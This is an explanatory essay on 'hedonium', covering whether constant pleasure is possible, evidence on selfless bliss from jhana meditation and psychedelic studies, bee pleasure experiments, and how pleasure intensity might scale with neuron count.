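| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | About 2 | About 0.002 |

The equation predicts ratings fairly well. The entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 2014 study, which mostly confirmed its results. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026), a version of the equation accounted for about two thirds of the variation in healthy people's ratings and just under half in a clinical sample. Prediction errors had more influence than expectations.

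But the equation summarises how people feel during a game in which rewards keep changing, and it may not apply to someone who receives the same reward for hours. The 2026 version also includes a term for gradual drift in happiness. A downward drift will eventually cancel the contribution of any steady reward, although a straight-line drift can't continue forever on a scale with a lowest point.

Later work by Rutledge weakens the case for the certain-reward term. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness depended on errors in predicting *whether* a reward would come, which people needed to learn the task, and not on the size of the reward. If momentary happiness generally works this way, a constant reward would not raise the happiness of a mind with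 nothing left to learn.

Even then, the baseline constant *w*₀ would remain. A person with no recent rewards or surprises doesn't necessarily rate their happiness as zero. The equation doesn't explain this baseline, which might reflect a steady pleasant feeling or only how the person uses the rating scale.

### Epicurus and the causes of adaptation

Epicurus thought that pleasure continues after restoration is complete. He distinguished the pleasure of drinking from the settled pleasure of not being thirsty, and considered the settled kind greater. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* describes some Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the "limit of pleasure", beyond which pleasure can vary but not increase.

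If Epicurus was right, constant pleasure is easy to produce in anything conscious, because it only requires freedom from disturbance. The pleasure also could not be made more intense. His ancient rivals, the Cyrenaics, objected that being free from pain is like being asleep. Their objection has some force, since a painless experience can be neutral.

The German patient's ratings partly fit Epicurus's view, because his happiness peaked at the setting where his anxiety disappeared. But at 5 volts he felt both ecstatic and anxious, and that ecstasy is hard to describe as an absence of disturbance. If the reports are accurate, steady bliss during meditation would be better evidence for settled pleasure than any electrode experiment.

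A second reply is that theories of change confuse what makes pleasure fade in brains with what pleasure is. People stop noticing the smell of their own house because the cells that detect it respond less and less. It doesn't follow that a smell consists in a change of smell. The same applies to Hobbes's example. When experimenters hold an image still on the retina, it disappears within seconds, as Hobbes might have predicted. But the neurons have stopped responding to it, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they kept responding at the same rate.

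Pleasure fades in animals for a good evolutionary reason, since an animal whose pleasure from a meal never faded might not look for another. Hedonium doesn't need to look for anything, so its builder could leave out the mechanisms that make pleasure fade. This reply is convincing against the evidence from electrodes and satiety, because all of it comes from brains that adapt. It doesn't refute Joffily and Coricelli, who define valence as a change. On their definition, a constant state would be neutral even in a machine that never adapted. The better argument against them is that some bad feelings seem to last without getting worse.

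### Whether a constant signal represents anything good

Many philosophers and scientists think pleasure represents something, such as things going well for the animal. A constant signal seems badly suited to this. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" gives the driver no information, because it would show the same thing if the tank were empty.

But the stuck gauge still reads "full", and it is wrong if the tank is empty. It can be wrong because the dial has other positions and because drivers use it to decide when to stop for fuel. The German patient at 4 volts was similar. The current carried no information about his life, but it acted on a brain that had spent 33 years responding differently to good and bad events, so his happiness could misrepresent how well things were going.

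The pleasure might not last if the rest of the brain adjusted its baseline to the constant input, as eyes adjust to a bright room. The same signal would then indicate only that nothing had changed. The circuits stimulated by the electrode could stay as active as ever while the person felt ordinary. A builder who wanted to prevent this would have to keep both the baseline and the signal constant.

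Unlike the stuck gauge, a circuit that had carried only one value since it was made would have no lower values, no history of tracking anything and nothing that used its output. An observer would have no more reason to interpret its signal as "good" than as "bad" or as a time of day. The builder could give it a range of possible values and a simple mechanism that would respond if the value dropped, and then never let it drop. Whether these unused capacities would matter depends on whether a state has to play its role or only be fit to play it, and functionalists disagree about that.

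Someone who thinks pleasure is a felt quality can say none of this matters, because a feeling can be pleasant without representing anything. Constant pleasure would then be possible even in a circuit with a single fixed value. But the builder could no longer identify the right value by working out what the signal represents, and would need some other way to tell a circuit in constant pleasure from one in constant pain.

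## Bliss without a sense of self in meditation and on psychedelics

Some meditators report strong pleasure while sitting still with their eyes closed, with no outside cause such as a drug or an electrode. Many also say that their thoughts and their sense of being a separate person fade. People who take certain psychedelic drugs describe losing both faster and more violently. Because both groups can describe the experience afterwards, their reports are the main evidence on whether pleasure needs a self-model.

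### Eight stages of absorption

The jhanas are states of deep absorption that Buddhist meditators enter in a fixed order, often by concentrating on the breath. Modern researchers count eight. A few meditators go on to a further state, cessation, and report having had no experience at all during it. The table follows Access to Insight's translation of the *Bahuvedaniya Sutta*, one of the Buddha's discourses.

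| Stage | What the meditator has left behind | What the meditator experiences |
|---|---|---|
| First jhana | Pleasures of the senses | Rapture and pleasure, with deliberate thought |
| Second | Deliberate thought and evaluation | Rapture and pleasure, with a unified mind |
| Third | Rapture | Pleasure in the body, with equanimity |
| Fourth | Pleasure and pain | Equanimity, neither pleasant nor painful |
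| Fifth | Perception of physical things | Infinite space |
| Sixth | Infinite space | Infinite consciousness |
| Seventh | Infinite consciousness | Nothingness |
| Eighth | Nothingness | "Neither perception nor non-perception" |
| Cessation | Perception and feeling | No experience |

In the second jhana, deliberate thought stops while rapture (an excited kind of joy) and pleasure continue. If this description is accurate, people can feel intense pleasure without consciously evaluating anything. But rapture fades in the third jhana, and pleasure ends in the fourth. This is a problem for hedonium, because someone who kept simplifying a happy mind might end up with one that was conscious and calm but neutral rather than happy.

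The same discourse also contains a more hopeful view. The Buddha ranks every stage as a greater pleasure than the one before, including the fourth jhana and even cessation. In the discourse, a carpenter and a monk disagree about whether neutral feeling is a third kind of feeling or a refined pleasure. When another monk, Ananda, reports the argument, the Buddha says that both are right and that he does not reserve the word "pleasure" for pleasant feelings. In another discourse, *Unbinding*, the monk Sariputta is asked how there can be pleasure without any feeling. He replies that the absence of feeling is the pleasure. He reasons that thoughts or feelings left over from an earlier stage would trouble the meditator, as pain troubles a healthy person, so losing them is an improvement.

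An improvement need not feel good, however. Meditators feel nothing during cessation, so it contains no pleasure, whatever its value. The fourth jhana is harder to classify because the meditator is still conscious and may feel a quiet contentment that many people would call pleasant.

Prest and Berryman (2026), in *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, argue that experience becomes more positive at every stage. They think that holding a perception together takes a slight, unpleasant mental tension, and that each jhana releases more of it. They describe the fourth jhana as both free from pleasure and deeply fulfilling, so perhaps only a coarser kind of pleasure disappears there. But they relied on Buddhist texts and the accounts of advanced meditators, and did not measure anyone's feelings. Their theory also doesn't explain why releasing the last of the tension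 would feel good rather than neutral.

In the third jhana, the meditator still feels pleasure in the body. Another discourse on Access to Insight compares this pleasure to cool water soaking a lotus from its roots to its tip. Prest and Berryman think a faint sense of someone having the experience lasts into the seventh jhana. If so, the rapture ends long before the sense of self does, and the jhanas are not a clear case of intense bliss without a sense of self.

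### Scans of people in jhana

The first brain recordings of jhana come from one man. Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, scanned a 53-year-old with about 6,000 hours of practice as he moved from the second jhana to the fifth, spending roughly two minutes in each. They left out the first jhana, which meditators describe as the most physically intense, because it made his head move too much, and they stopped after the fifth because the scanner's memory was full.

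Activity in the meditator's nucleus accumbens rose steeply in the second jhana, returned to near its resting level in the third, and was lower still in the fifth. This roughly fits the traditional account, in which joy fades. But activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex peaked in the fourth jhana, when he should have been less joyful. Hagerty and colleagues suspect that something distracted him then, although he did not mention a distraction. They also could not tell dopamine activity from opioid activity in the accumbens, so the rise there may reflect wanting as well as liking.

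Matthew Sacchet's group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard uses 7-tesla scanners, which can show much smaller structures. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues collected four hours of scans from one expert over 27 sessions for *Intensive whole-brain 7T MRI case study of volitional control of brain activity*. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* reports that the orbitofrontal cortex was among the regions that gave consistent readings across repeated sessions in every jhana. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* describes a 52-year-old teacher with at least 20,000 hours of practice. *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025) reports 29 sessions of EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) from a meditator with similar experience. These papers may well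 all concern the same man. If so, consistent results across them would not show whether other people's brains do the same.

Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) ran the first group study with these scanners, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*. They scanned 20 participants, who had practised for about 20,500 hours on average, in all eight jhanas. For comparison, the participants also counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled the past week's events. The researchers measured how similar the signal in each tiny patch of brain was to the signals in neighbouring patches, which they treat as a sign of activity. This similarity fell in the prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex and rose towards the back of the brain. Hagerty and colleagues had found higher activity in the middle of the orbitofrontal cortex during jhana, though with a different measure.

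The group study cannot show whether pleasure faded, because participants rated bliss or joy only for the first two jhanas. They rated contentment for the third, equanimity for the fourth and formlessness for the rest. A run through all eight jhanas took about 34 minutes on average, too short to show whether anyone could keep bliss constant for hours.

The researchers then compared the scans with maps that summarise many earlier brain studies. Scans taken during jhana resembled the maps for attention and were negatively associated with the maps for emotion, mood and valence, more strongly in the deeper stages. This negative association was already present in the early jhanas, when participants reported bliss, so it does not by itself show that feeling was fading.

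Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three men who could enter cessation for about 15 minutes at a time. The men reported no experience during it, yet the comparison with earlier studies again showed a positive association with attention and a negative one with emotion and valence. Because the method gives such similar results for blissful absorption and for a state with no reported experience, it is not detecting pleasure.

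Software that recognises jhana would have the same weakness, because it could learn to identify the state from signs of steady attention without detecting anything about how it feels. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation* (2026) uses such software on scans of 20 meditators and one intensively studied case.

In *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025), ten meditators alternated between jhana and ordinary mindfulness of breathing on four days of a retreat. The clearest result about experience came from their own reports, in which sensory experience faded more in jhana than in mindfulness, and progressively across the first four stages of jhana. Murat Aydede holds that pleasantness cannot exist without a sensation to modify. If he is right, pleasure should weaken as sensations disappear, which is what the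 traditional account of jhana describes. But people in deep concentration lose several things at once, so the fading of sensations may not be what ends the pleasure.

### Whether pure awareness is pleasant

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses the term "minimal phenomenal experience" for the simplest form of consciousness, which many meditators call pure awareness. Yang and Potash's group describe it as having no inner narrative, sensory imagery or emotional tone, which would make it neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

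Meditators do not always describe it that way. For *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) asked people online to rate their experiences of pure awareness on 92 items. They could use 1,403 of the 3,627 responses, most of them from people who meditated regularly, usually in the Vipassana or Zen traditions. Gamma and Metzinger grouped the items that people tended to rate alike, and one of the groups was "Peace, Bliss and Silence".

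So at least some people consider bliss part of pure awareness. But it may only accompany the awareness, since a person who has just stopped worrying may feel wonderful for a while for that reason alone. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because people filled it in from memory and described whole episodes.

If pure awareness is sometimes neutral, then a mind can be conscious without feeling pleasure, and anyone building hedonium would have to avoid making such a mind.

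### Losing the self on psychedelics

Researchers call the loss of the sense of self on psychedelics "ego dissolution". They often measure it with the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, a list of eight statements, such as "I lost all sense of ego", which people rate from 0 to 100. The inventory doesn't define "self" or "ego", so one person may give a rating of 100 after forgetting their own name, and another after losing track of where their body ends.

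*Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on how meditation and psychedelics alter the sense of self. Raphaël Millière distinguishes the self of a person's life story from a simpler bodily self, which includes the sense of owning a body and being located somewhere. The philosopher Dan Zahavi adds a still simpler "minimal self", which is just the fact that an experience is present to whoever is having it.

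In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi (2026) looked for these layers in 411 written accounts of taking 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting and very powerful psychedelic. Almost all came from Erowid, a website that collects anonymous reports of drug use. Just over half of the 411 described some kind of ego dissolution. The table shows the share of accounts that mentioned each kind of loss.

| What was lost | Example | Share of accounts |
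|---|---|---|
| Thinking of oneself as a particular person | No sense of identity or of being human | 5.6% |
| Ownership or control of one's thoughts | Racing thoughts that did not seem to be one's own | 2.2% |
| Ownership or control of one's body | Having no body, or one with its parts scrambled | 9.5% |
| A place in space or time | Being outside time | 15.6% |
| Nearly everything except the bare subject | Not knowing what "me" was | 16.8% |

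People wrote only about what struck them, so the real figures may be higher. In 12.9% of the accounts, the self became more vivid or seemed to expand rather than weakening, and one person felt immersed in a world made entirely of their own ego.

Complete loss of the sense of self seems to be rare. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness* describes interviews and EEG recordings from ceremonies where people took the drug. In only the most extreme cases, people lost all experience of self but remained aware. Day and Zahavi cite a clinical study in which most people kept some sense of self even at high doses. They also cite an analysis, by one of them, of 1,895 reports on LSD, psilocybin, mescaline and DMT, which found that these drugs could remove every layer of the self except the minimal self.

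*Body image phenomenology in reports of psychedelic and meditative experiences* compares 90 accounts of psychedelic experiences with 48 of meditation. People on psychedelics more often lost all sense of their body, while meditators more often felt their body's boundaries dissolve but still felt present in it. A blissful meditator may therefore still have much of their bodily sense of self.

### Bliss and terror

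The best evidence for pleasure with very little self is an account of 5-MeO-DMT that the philosopher Chris Letheby quotes. The writer saw nothing, not even blackness, and no longer remembered having had a sense of sight. Despite this "extreme sensory deprivation", he felt joy that seemed infinite. If he had no sensations at all, the account also counts against Aydede's view. But he might have lost sight and hearing and still felt a diffuse bodily warmth, and a feeling that fills the whole body is hard to distinguish from one that has no location.

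Other people describe horror. One wrote that he was not experiencing terror but "was terror". The journalist Michael Pollan felt his "I" blow apart on the same drug, and complained that the terror remained. Day and Zahavi note that terror and ecstasy are both common, but they do not give separate figures. In 7.5% of the accounts, the return of the ordinary self felt like a euphoric rebirth, so some of the joy people remember came after the self was back.

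Psilocybin can also produce both fear and bliss. In a 2006 study by Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, 36 healthy volunteers took a high dose, and about a third felt strong or extreme fear at some point. Yet most had what the researchers classed as a complete mystical experience, which had to include a sense of unity and a deeply positive mood. These figures cover whole sessions, so they don't show how people felt when their sense of self was weakest. More recent studies that link ego dissolution to later improvements in depression and anxiety don't show this either, because a terrifying hour might help someone as much as a blissful one.

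Losing the sense of self can therefore be pleasant or unpleasant. Some people report terror as the self dissolves, so less self does not always mean more pleasure. Others report infinite joy without any sense of having a life story or a body, which suggests that pleasure does not depend on either. Whatever makes these experiences good or bad seems to be separate from the layers of self that disappear.

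### Whether a bare subject is left

Letheby thinks that in the most extreme cases even the minimal self disappears. He argues that people on 5-MeO-DMT can have experiences that do not seem to be happening to anyone. Day and Zahavi object that somebody must have been there to be terrified, since an event cannot be frightening unless it matters to someone.

Their objection gives a reason to think that terror needs a subject, meaning something that has the experience, but it doesn't show that the subject must have a self-model. Fear of death probably does require some idea of oneself, because it is about one's own end, and Pollan wondered at the time whether he was dying. The objection is weaker for bliss, which doesn't have to be about anything.

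Day and Zahavi also hold that consciousness always involves a minimal self, because a conscious state differs from an unconscious one in being present to itself. They call the search for exceptions misguided. If they are right, no drug report could count for or against their view. Millière now agrees that all conscious states are present to themselves, but he does not think this should be called self-consciousness, so that part of the dispute is mostly about words.

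The dispute makes little difference to someone trying to build hedonium. If Zahavi is right, every pleasure has a subject, but the subject comes with any experience, so nobody would need to build it separately. Pleasure needs no subject at all if Letheby is right. Whether pleasure needs a self-model matters more to the builder, because a self-model requires additional machinery.

### Metzinger's conditions for suffering

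Metzinger has proposed four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious self-model.
3. Some of its states have negative valence, and these states are part of its self-model.
4. The self-model is "transparent", so the system cannot recognise it as a model and takes it to be simply what it is.

The fourth condition makes suffering inescapable. A person in agony cannot regard the agony as a feature of a model in the brain, the way a person watching a film can remember that the villain is an actor. The system cannot avoid identifying with the bad state. Metzinger calls the smallest unit of suffering a negative self-model moment.

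If pleasure has matching conditions, each piece of hedonium would need a self-model that represents it as being in a good state, and it would have to be unable to recognize that model as a model. This need not require much memory or thought, but it requires considerably more than a reward circuit.

Taken literally, Pollan's report is a problem for Metzinger, because it describes terror after the self had gone. Metzinger could answer that Pollan lost his familiar self but kept a simpler one. He could also point to the person who "was terror", who seems to have identified completely with a bad state. The account of infinite joy is just as ambiguous, because its writer says "I" throughout, which could reflect a surviving self or just English grammar.

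Metzinger's conditions are for suffering, which is more than an unpleasant sensation, and this is a better reason to doubt that pleasure must meet them too. An experienced meditator may notice a pain in the knee without identifying with it, and may not suffer from it even though it is still unpleasant. By the same reasoning, a sensation could be pleasant even if nobody identified with it. It might not amount to happiness, but hedonium requires only pleasure.

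Identification may work in opposite directions for good and bad feelings. Being unable to get away from a pain is a large part of why it is terrible, but people can enjoy a pleasure without being trapped in it. Prest and Berryman describe experience becoming more pleasant as meditators cling to it less. If that is accurate, identifying with a state makes suffering worse and does not add to bliss. But Buddhist teachers have told meditators for centuries that letting go feels good, so people trained in that tradition may partly be reporting what they expected to find.

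### How anyone could remember having no self

A person who says "I had no self" seems to be remembering something that happened to them. They must have stored a memory during the experience, and they now recognise it as part of their own past. Critics conclude that some sense of self must have been present all along.

Millière and Albert Newen replied to this objection in *Selfless Memories* (2024), arguing that people can represent themselves when they recall an episode even if they did not represent themselves during it. A photograph taken by a camera on a timer does not show the photographer, but its owner still knows which holiday it came from. Similarly, a memory of pure bliss might contain no self and still belong with a person's other memories, such as those of lighting the pipe and waking on the sofa.

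This is a good answer to the claim that selfless states are impossible to report, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. Many people in Day and Zahavi's collection said they could not properly describe, understand or even remember what had happened, and Pollan said he was grasping at metaphors. Words such as "self" and "ego" also mean different things to different people, and almost none of the writers explained what they meant by them.

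Reports can also mislead if people confuse a state with its aftermath. The meditators in the cessation study reported no experience during cessation, but afterwards they typically felt lasting peace, and some felt a deep joy. These men carefully distinguished the two, but someone less practised might come round feeling joyful and conclude that cessation itself had been blissful.

Asking people to signal during the experience would reduce the reliance on memory, but signaling may disturb the state. Participants in the jhana group study pressed a button at each new stage, but one did not press it when entering the seventh and eighth jhanas because doing so would have interrupted the meditation. To press at the right moment, a person has to notice a change, remember the instruction and move a finger, so anyone who can do this still has some abilities that a mind without memory or cognition would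 lack.

### What the brain keeps

Meditation and psychedelics leave every part of the brain in place. The meditators had spent thousands of hours training otherwise ordinary brains, and the drug users' sense of self came back when the drug wore off. In both groups, the hotspots, the cortex and nearly everything else that might support pleasure were still active, though in an unusual pattern.

A self-model can also work without appearing in experience. People do not normally feel their brains tracking where their limbs are, but they notice at once if the tracking stops. A meditator who no longer feels any boundary between body and world can still breathe and press a button with the correct finger. The brain must therefore still be using some of its representation of the body, and the pleasure might depend on that representation.

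Reports of selfless bliss are therefore much better evidence about what pleasure has to feel like than about what is needed to produce it. They make it likely that someone can feel pleasure without feeling like a particular person with a past, and perhaps without feeling that they have a body. They don't show that pleasure would remain if the mechanisms behind those feelings were removed, because no meditator has tested this.

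Before each session, the three men in the cessation study formed an intention to stay in cessation for about 15 minutes. By their own account, they then experienced nothing until it ended. Yang and Kadambi's group do not know how an intention formed beforehand could control when the men came out. Something in the men's brains must have kept working towards the end of the session without, as far as they could tell, any awareness of time.

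## Bees, humans and whether intensity grows with brain size

Meditators and drug users have whole human brains, with about 86 billion neurons each, while a bee has about one million and no cortex. If bees feel pleasure, a very small brain is enough for it. Their pleasure might still be much weaker than a person's, and a builder of hedonium would need to know whether it is before choosing between one large mind and many small ones.

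### Sugar and optimism in bumblebees

In 2016 Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka tested whether a treat could put bumblebees in something like a good mood. They trained 24 bees to enter a cylinder containing sugar water, under a card of one colour, and to avoid a cylinder containing plain water, under a card of another colour on the opposite side of the arena. The researchers then presented cards whose colour and position lay between the two. Just before this test, half the bees drank a drop of strong sugar solution, which filled less than a twentieth of their stomachs. These bees entered the cylinder under the middle card sooner than the others did, as if they expected sugar there.

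The treat did not simply make the bees more active or curious, since they flew no faster afterwards and were no quicker to try cards unlike those in their training. In another experiment, a padded device squeezed each bee for three seconds to imitate a spider's ambush, and bees that had just had the treat went back to feeding sooner. A drug that blocks dopamine removed both effects. The researchers also tried drugs that block octopamine and serotonin, but only in the ambush experiment, where the treated bees still went back to feeding sooner.

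*Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) points out that earlier researchers might have described the same behavior as an increase in the motivation to feed. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) replies that motivation is itself a mental state, so this description only replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. The reply does little to establish pleasure, because wanting is a mental state too. In rats, extra dopamine increases wanting without changing liking, so an effect that disappears without dopamine may well be an effect on wanting.

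Another explanation involves only learning. Animals trained to approach one colour and avoid another often respond most strongly to a colour slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) reports that a treat made bees respond more to an ambiguous colour but less to a new one, which amounts to a smaller peak shift. When the experimenters changed the training so that no peak shift occurred, the treat made no difference. A good mood might change how bees generalise from their training, but so might something much simpler.

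More recent tests make bees choose between two places, so speed no longer matters. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward* (2024), shaking or trapping bees made them less likely to choose the place associated with a large reward. In 2025, Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues found the opposite effect after giving bees a treat, as Mendl describes in *Shared feelings?* (2026). For some of the bees, a blue maze meant a rich sugar solution in the right arm and a green maze meant a weaker one in the left. When the maze was a colour in between, bees that had just had a treat tended to choose the arm associated with the richer solution.

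Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues also found that optimism could spread between bees. After a bee spent 30 seconds with one that had just had a treat, it approached ambiguous flowers more quickly, but not if the two had met in the dark. The first bee had swallowed nothing, so sugar in its body cannot explain the change. But a well-fed companion may be a sign of nearby food, which could increase wanting. Mendl considers the results good evidence of a positive state in bees, but notes that scientists can only infer whether an animal consciously feels such a state.

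### A taste test for bees

In July 2026 Yonghe Zhou, Fei Peng, Andrew Barron and colleagues published a bee version of the taste reactivity test. They gave bumblebees from 18 colonies droplets of plain, sweet, salty or bitter water and filmed them in slow motion. *Bees 'facial expressions' may be a sign of their inner lives* (Barron, 2026) reports that bees kept extending and retracting their tongues in empty air after finishing a sweet droplet. After sampling salty water, they backed away, shook their heads and wiped their tongues.

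Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats* (2026) explains how the researchers tried to rule out reflexes. They warmed bees to 40°C, which dehydrated them, and then offered the salty water again. The bees drank it and made the tongue movements that normally follow sugar. Rats react similarly to concentrated salt water when they are short of salt.

The researchers also separated the tongue movements from eating. They mixed salt into the sugar, tested bees that were nearly full, or offered weak sugar straight after a rich solution. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the bees almost always drank but rarely made the movements afterwards. Dopamine and octopamine made bees keener to feed without increasing the movements, whereas anandamide, an endocannabinoid, increased only the movements. Endocannabinoids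 also increase liking in the rat's accumbens hotspot, although a bee's brain has no accumbens.

This is better evidence for pleasure than the optimism tests, because it separates liking from wanting, but it is open to the same doubt as the evidence from rats. Wang (2026), in *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* (“Bees have an inner world”), quotes the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who accepts that bees evaluate tastes flexibly but not that the experiments show pleasure as humans define it. The dehydration result doesn't remove the doubt, since even a rat with only a brainstem accepts or rejects a taste depending on how full it is. Barron agrees that the study does not prove that bees feel anything.

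Anyone who takes a rat's tongue movements as a sign of pleasure now has similar grounds for attributing pleasure to bees. Someone who thinks feeling requires a cortex can dismiss both animals' movements as evidence of pleasure. The rest of this section is about how strong bees' pleasure could be, assuming they feel any.

### Three views of what more neurons add

Much of the literature on this question is about how much animals should count in moral decisions. But many contributors assume that only pleasure and pain matter morally, and if so, their proposals depend on how intense those feelings are in different animals.

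The simplest view is that intensity rises with the number of neurons. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested weighing animals' interests by neuron count as “a very rough heuristic”. A person has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so one unit of human welfare would equal about 390 units of chicken welfare. Shriver illustrates the method in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* with ten people and 5,000 chickens who each gain two units. Measured in human units, the people gain 20 in total. Shriver gives the chickens' total as 12.82, but that counts only one unit per bird. The correct total is about 26, which is more than the people gain.

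Brian Tomasik, in *Is brain size morally relevant?* on the website Reducing Suffering, gives two reasons for giving large brains more moral weight. Large brains perform many operations in parallel, and someone could divide one in half to make two individuals. Surgeons have done something similar to treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. If experimenters then flash the word TAXABLE so that each hemisphere receives only part of it, the patient says “TAX” while the left hand writes “ABLE”.

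If two half-brains together feel exactly as much pleasure as the whole brain did, each feels half as much, and intensity is proportional to size. But dividing the brain may double the number of subjects, each with a pleasure as strong as before. The thought experiment therefore shows a connection between size and intensity only if the total amount of pleasure stays the same, and nobody has measured that total.

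On a second view, intensity depends on the range of states a mind can represent. Tomasik suggests that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain, because nothing worse is possible for it. By the same reasoning, a drop of sugar might be overwhelming to a bee. On one version of this view, intensity depends on the proportion of neurons that are active rather than the number active.

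The intensity of a pleasure cannot depend only on the proportion of neurons that fire. Suppose that 20 of a brain's 100 neurons fire during a pleasure. If we removed the 80 silent neurons and made the other 20 fire in the same pattern again, the proportion would rise from 20% to 100%. It would be strange if the pleasure became five times as strong, since the active neurons would be doing what they did before. Someone who thinks the silent neurons mattered because they *could* have fired might still expect some difference.

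More neurons might also let a mind distinguish more levels of pleasure without extending the range. Shriver reports two possibilities that Henry Shevlin contrasts. On the compression account, the new levels fit between the old extremes, like millimetre marks added to a ruler. A person might then notice a hundred grades of sweetness where a bee noticed ten, but the best of them might be no better for the person than for the bee. On the expansion account, the new levels push the extremes further apart.

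The remaining view is that extra hardware can produce more experiences without making any of them stronger. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have one experience between them or two. Physics doesn't settle this, since both sides agree about what the two brains are physically doing. Bostrom argues that there are two experiences, and points out that the answer matters because if copying a brain in severe pain added no pain, there would apparently be nothing wrong with making the copy.

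Two copies of a happy brain would then contain twice as much pleasure, though neither would be happier than the original. Bostrom also argues in *Quantity of experience* that a computer with unreliable parts, or one that does some of its work in parallel, can in some cases produce a fractional number of identical experiences. So there may be no sharp point at which thickening or doubling the hardware turns one pleasure into two.

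The parts of a human brain, however, do different jobs and depend on one another, unlike 86,000 separate bee brains. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has tried to compare the welfare of different species, considered whether a single brain might contain many conscious subsystems. Few groups of neurons inside a brain are likely to be conscious on standard versions of functionalism. The organisation recommends against acting on the idea.

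### Shriver's objections to counting neurons

Adam Shriver, who wrote the neuron-count report for Rethink Priorities, thinks that what neurons do matters far more than how many there are. Shriver imagines a small network in which a chain of five extra neurons replaces one direct connection. Each neuron in the chain always triggers the next, so the network responds to every input exactly as before. It has 62.5% more neurons, but it is hard to believe that any feeling in it would be 62.5% stronger.

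Shriver accepts that real brains tend to eliminate redundant neurons, so the example refutes the claim that the number of neurons alone determines intensity, but a defender can still use the number as a rough guide. Whether it is one depends on what the extra neurons usually do. Many have little to do with feeling, since a larger body needs more neurons just to sense and move its parts.

Evidence from human brains doesn't support a simple link either. Some studies associate greater pain with more tissue in the relevant regions, and others with less. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained software to recognise acute physical pain in brain scans with over 90% accuracy, using reduced activity in some places as well as increased activity in others. These studies compare people with one another, so they are weak evidence about a species with 86,000 times fewer neurons, but they make it doubtful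 that adding active neurons generally adds feeling.

Bees can do more than their neuron count would suggest. Rethink Priorities notes that bees can recognise an object with one sense after learning it with another, and that they seem to play. Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be only one part of a combined measure.

The same organisation took this broader approach in its 2023 estimates of animals' welfare ranges, meaning the distance between the best and the worst that an animal can feel. The median estimate for a bee was about 7% of a human's welfare range, with estimates running from zero to about 46%. That median is roughly 6,000 times higher than the figure from neuron counts alone, which is about 0.001%. The lower end of zero allows for the possibility that bees feel nothing. The estimates also depend heavily on which abilities count as evidence of intense feeling, since a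 clever animal does not necessarily feel strongly.

### One large mind or many small ones

Suppose that a mind with *n* neurons can feel pleasure of intensity *n*ᵃ. The exponent *a* represents an assumption about how quickly intensity grows with brain size. If *a* is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the intensity, and if *a* is 0, size makes no difference.

Now suppose that a builder has *N* neurons and divides them equally among *k* minds. Each mind has *N*/*k* neurons and an intensity of (*N*/*k*)ᵃ. Adding up all *k* minds gives:

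Total = *k* × (*N*/*k*)ᵃ = *N*ᵃ × *k*¹⁻ᵃ

The builder could use the 86 billion neurons of one human brain to make one human-sized mind or 86,000 bee-sized ones. The table sets the intensity of one bee's pleasure at 1.

| *a* | One human-sized mind | 86,000 bee-sized minds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 293 | 86,000 | The small minds have about 293 times as much |
| 1 | 86,000 | 86,000 | Equal |
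| 1.5 | About 25 million | 86,000 | The large mind has about 293 times as much |

The total grows with every further division when *a* is below 1, because the exponent 1 − *a* is then positive, and shrinks when *a* is above 1. Fitting the formula to the single comparison given by Rethink Priorities' median for bees yields an *a* of about 0.23. The 86,000 bee-sized minds would then together have about 6,000 times as much pleasure as the human-sized one.

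Taken literally, an *a* below 1 means that total pleasure is greatest when each mind has only one neuron. But a single neuron is very unlikely to feel anything. If a mind needs at least *m* neurons to feel at all, the best plan is to make minds of exactly that size. If *a* is 0.5 and *m* is 10,000, the builder can make 8.6 million minds, each with pleasure a tenth as intense as a bee's, for a total equal to that of 860,000 bees. If *m* is 10 million, 86,000 bee-sized minds contain no pleasure, whatever the value of *a*. Small minds therefore produce more total pleasure only if *a* is below 1 and each mind is large enough to feel something. Whether *m* could be as low as ten, as it would have to be for some very small artificial networks to feel anything, is a separate question.

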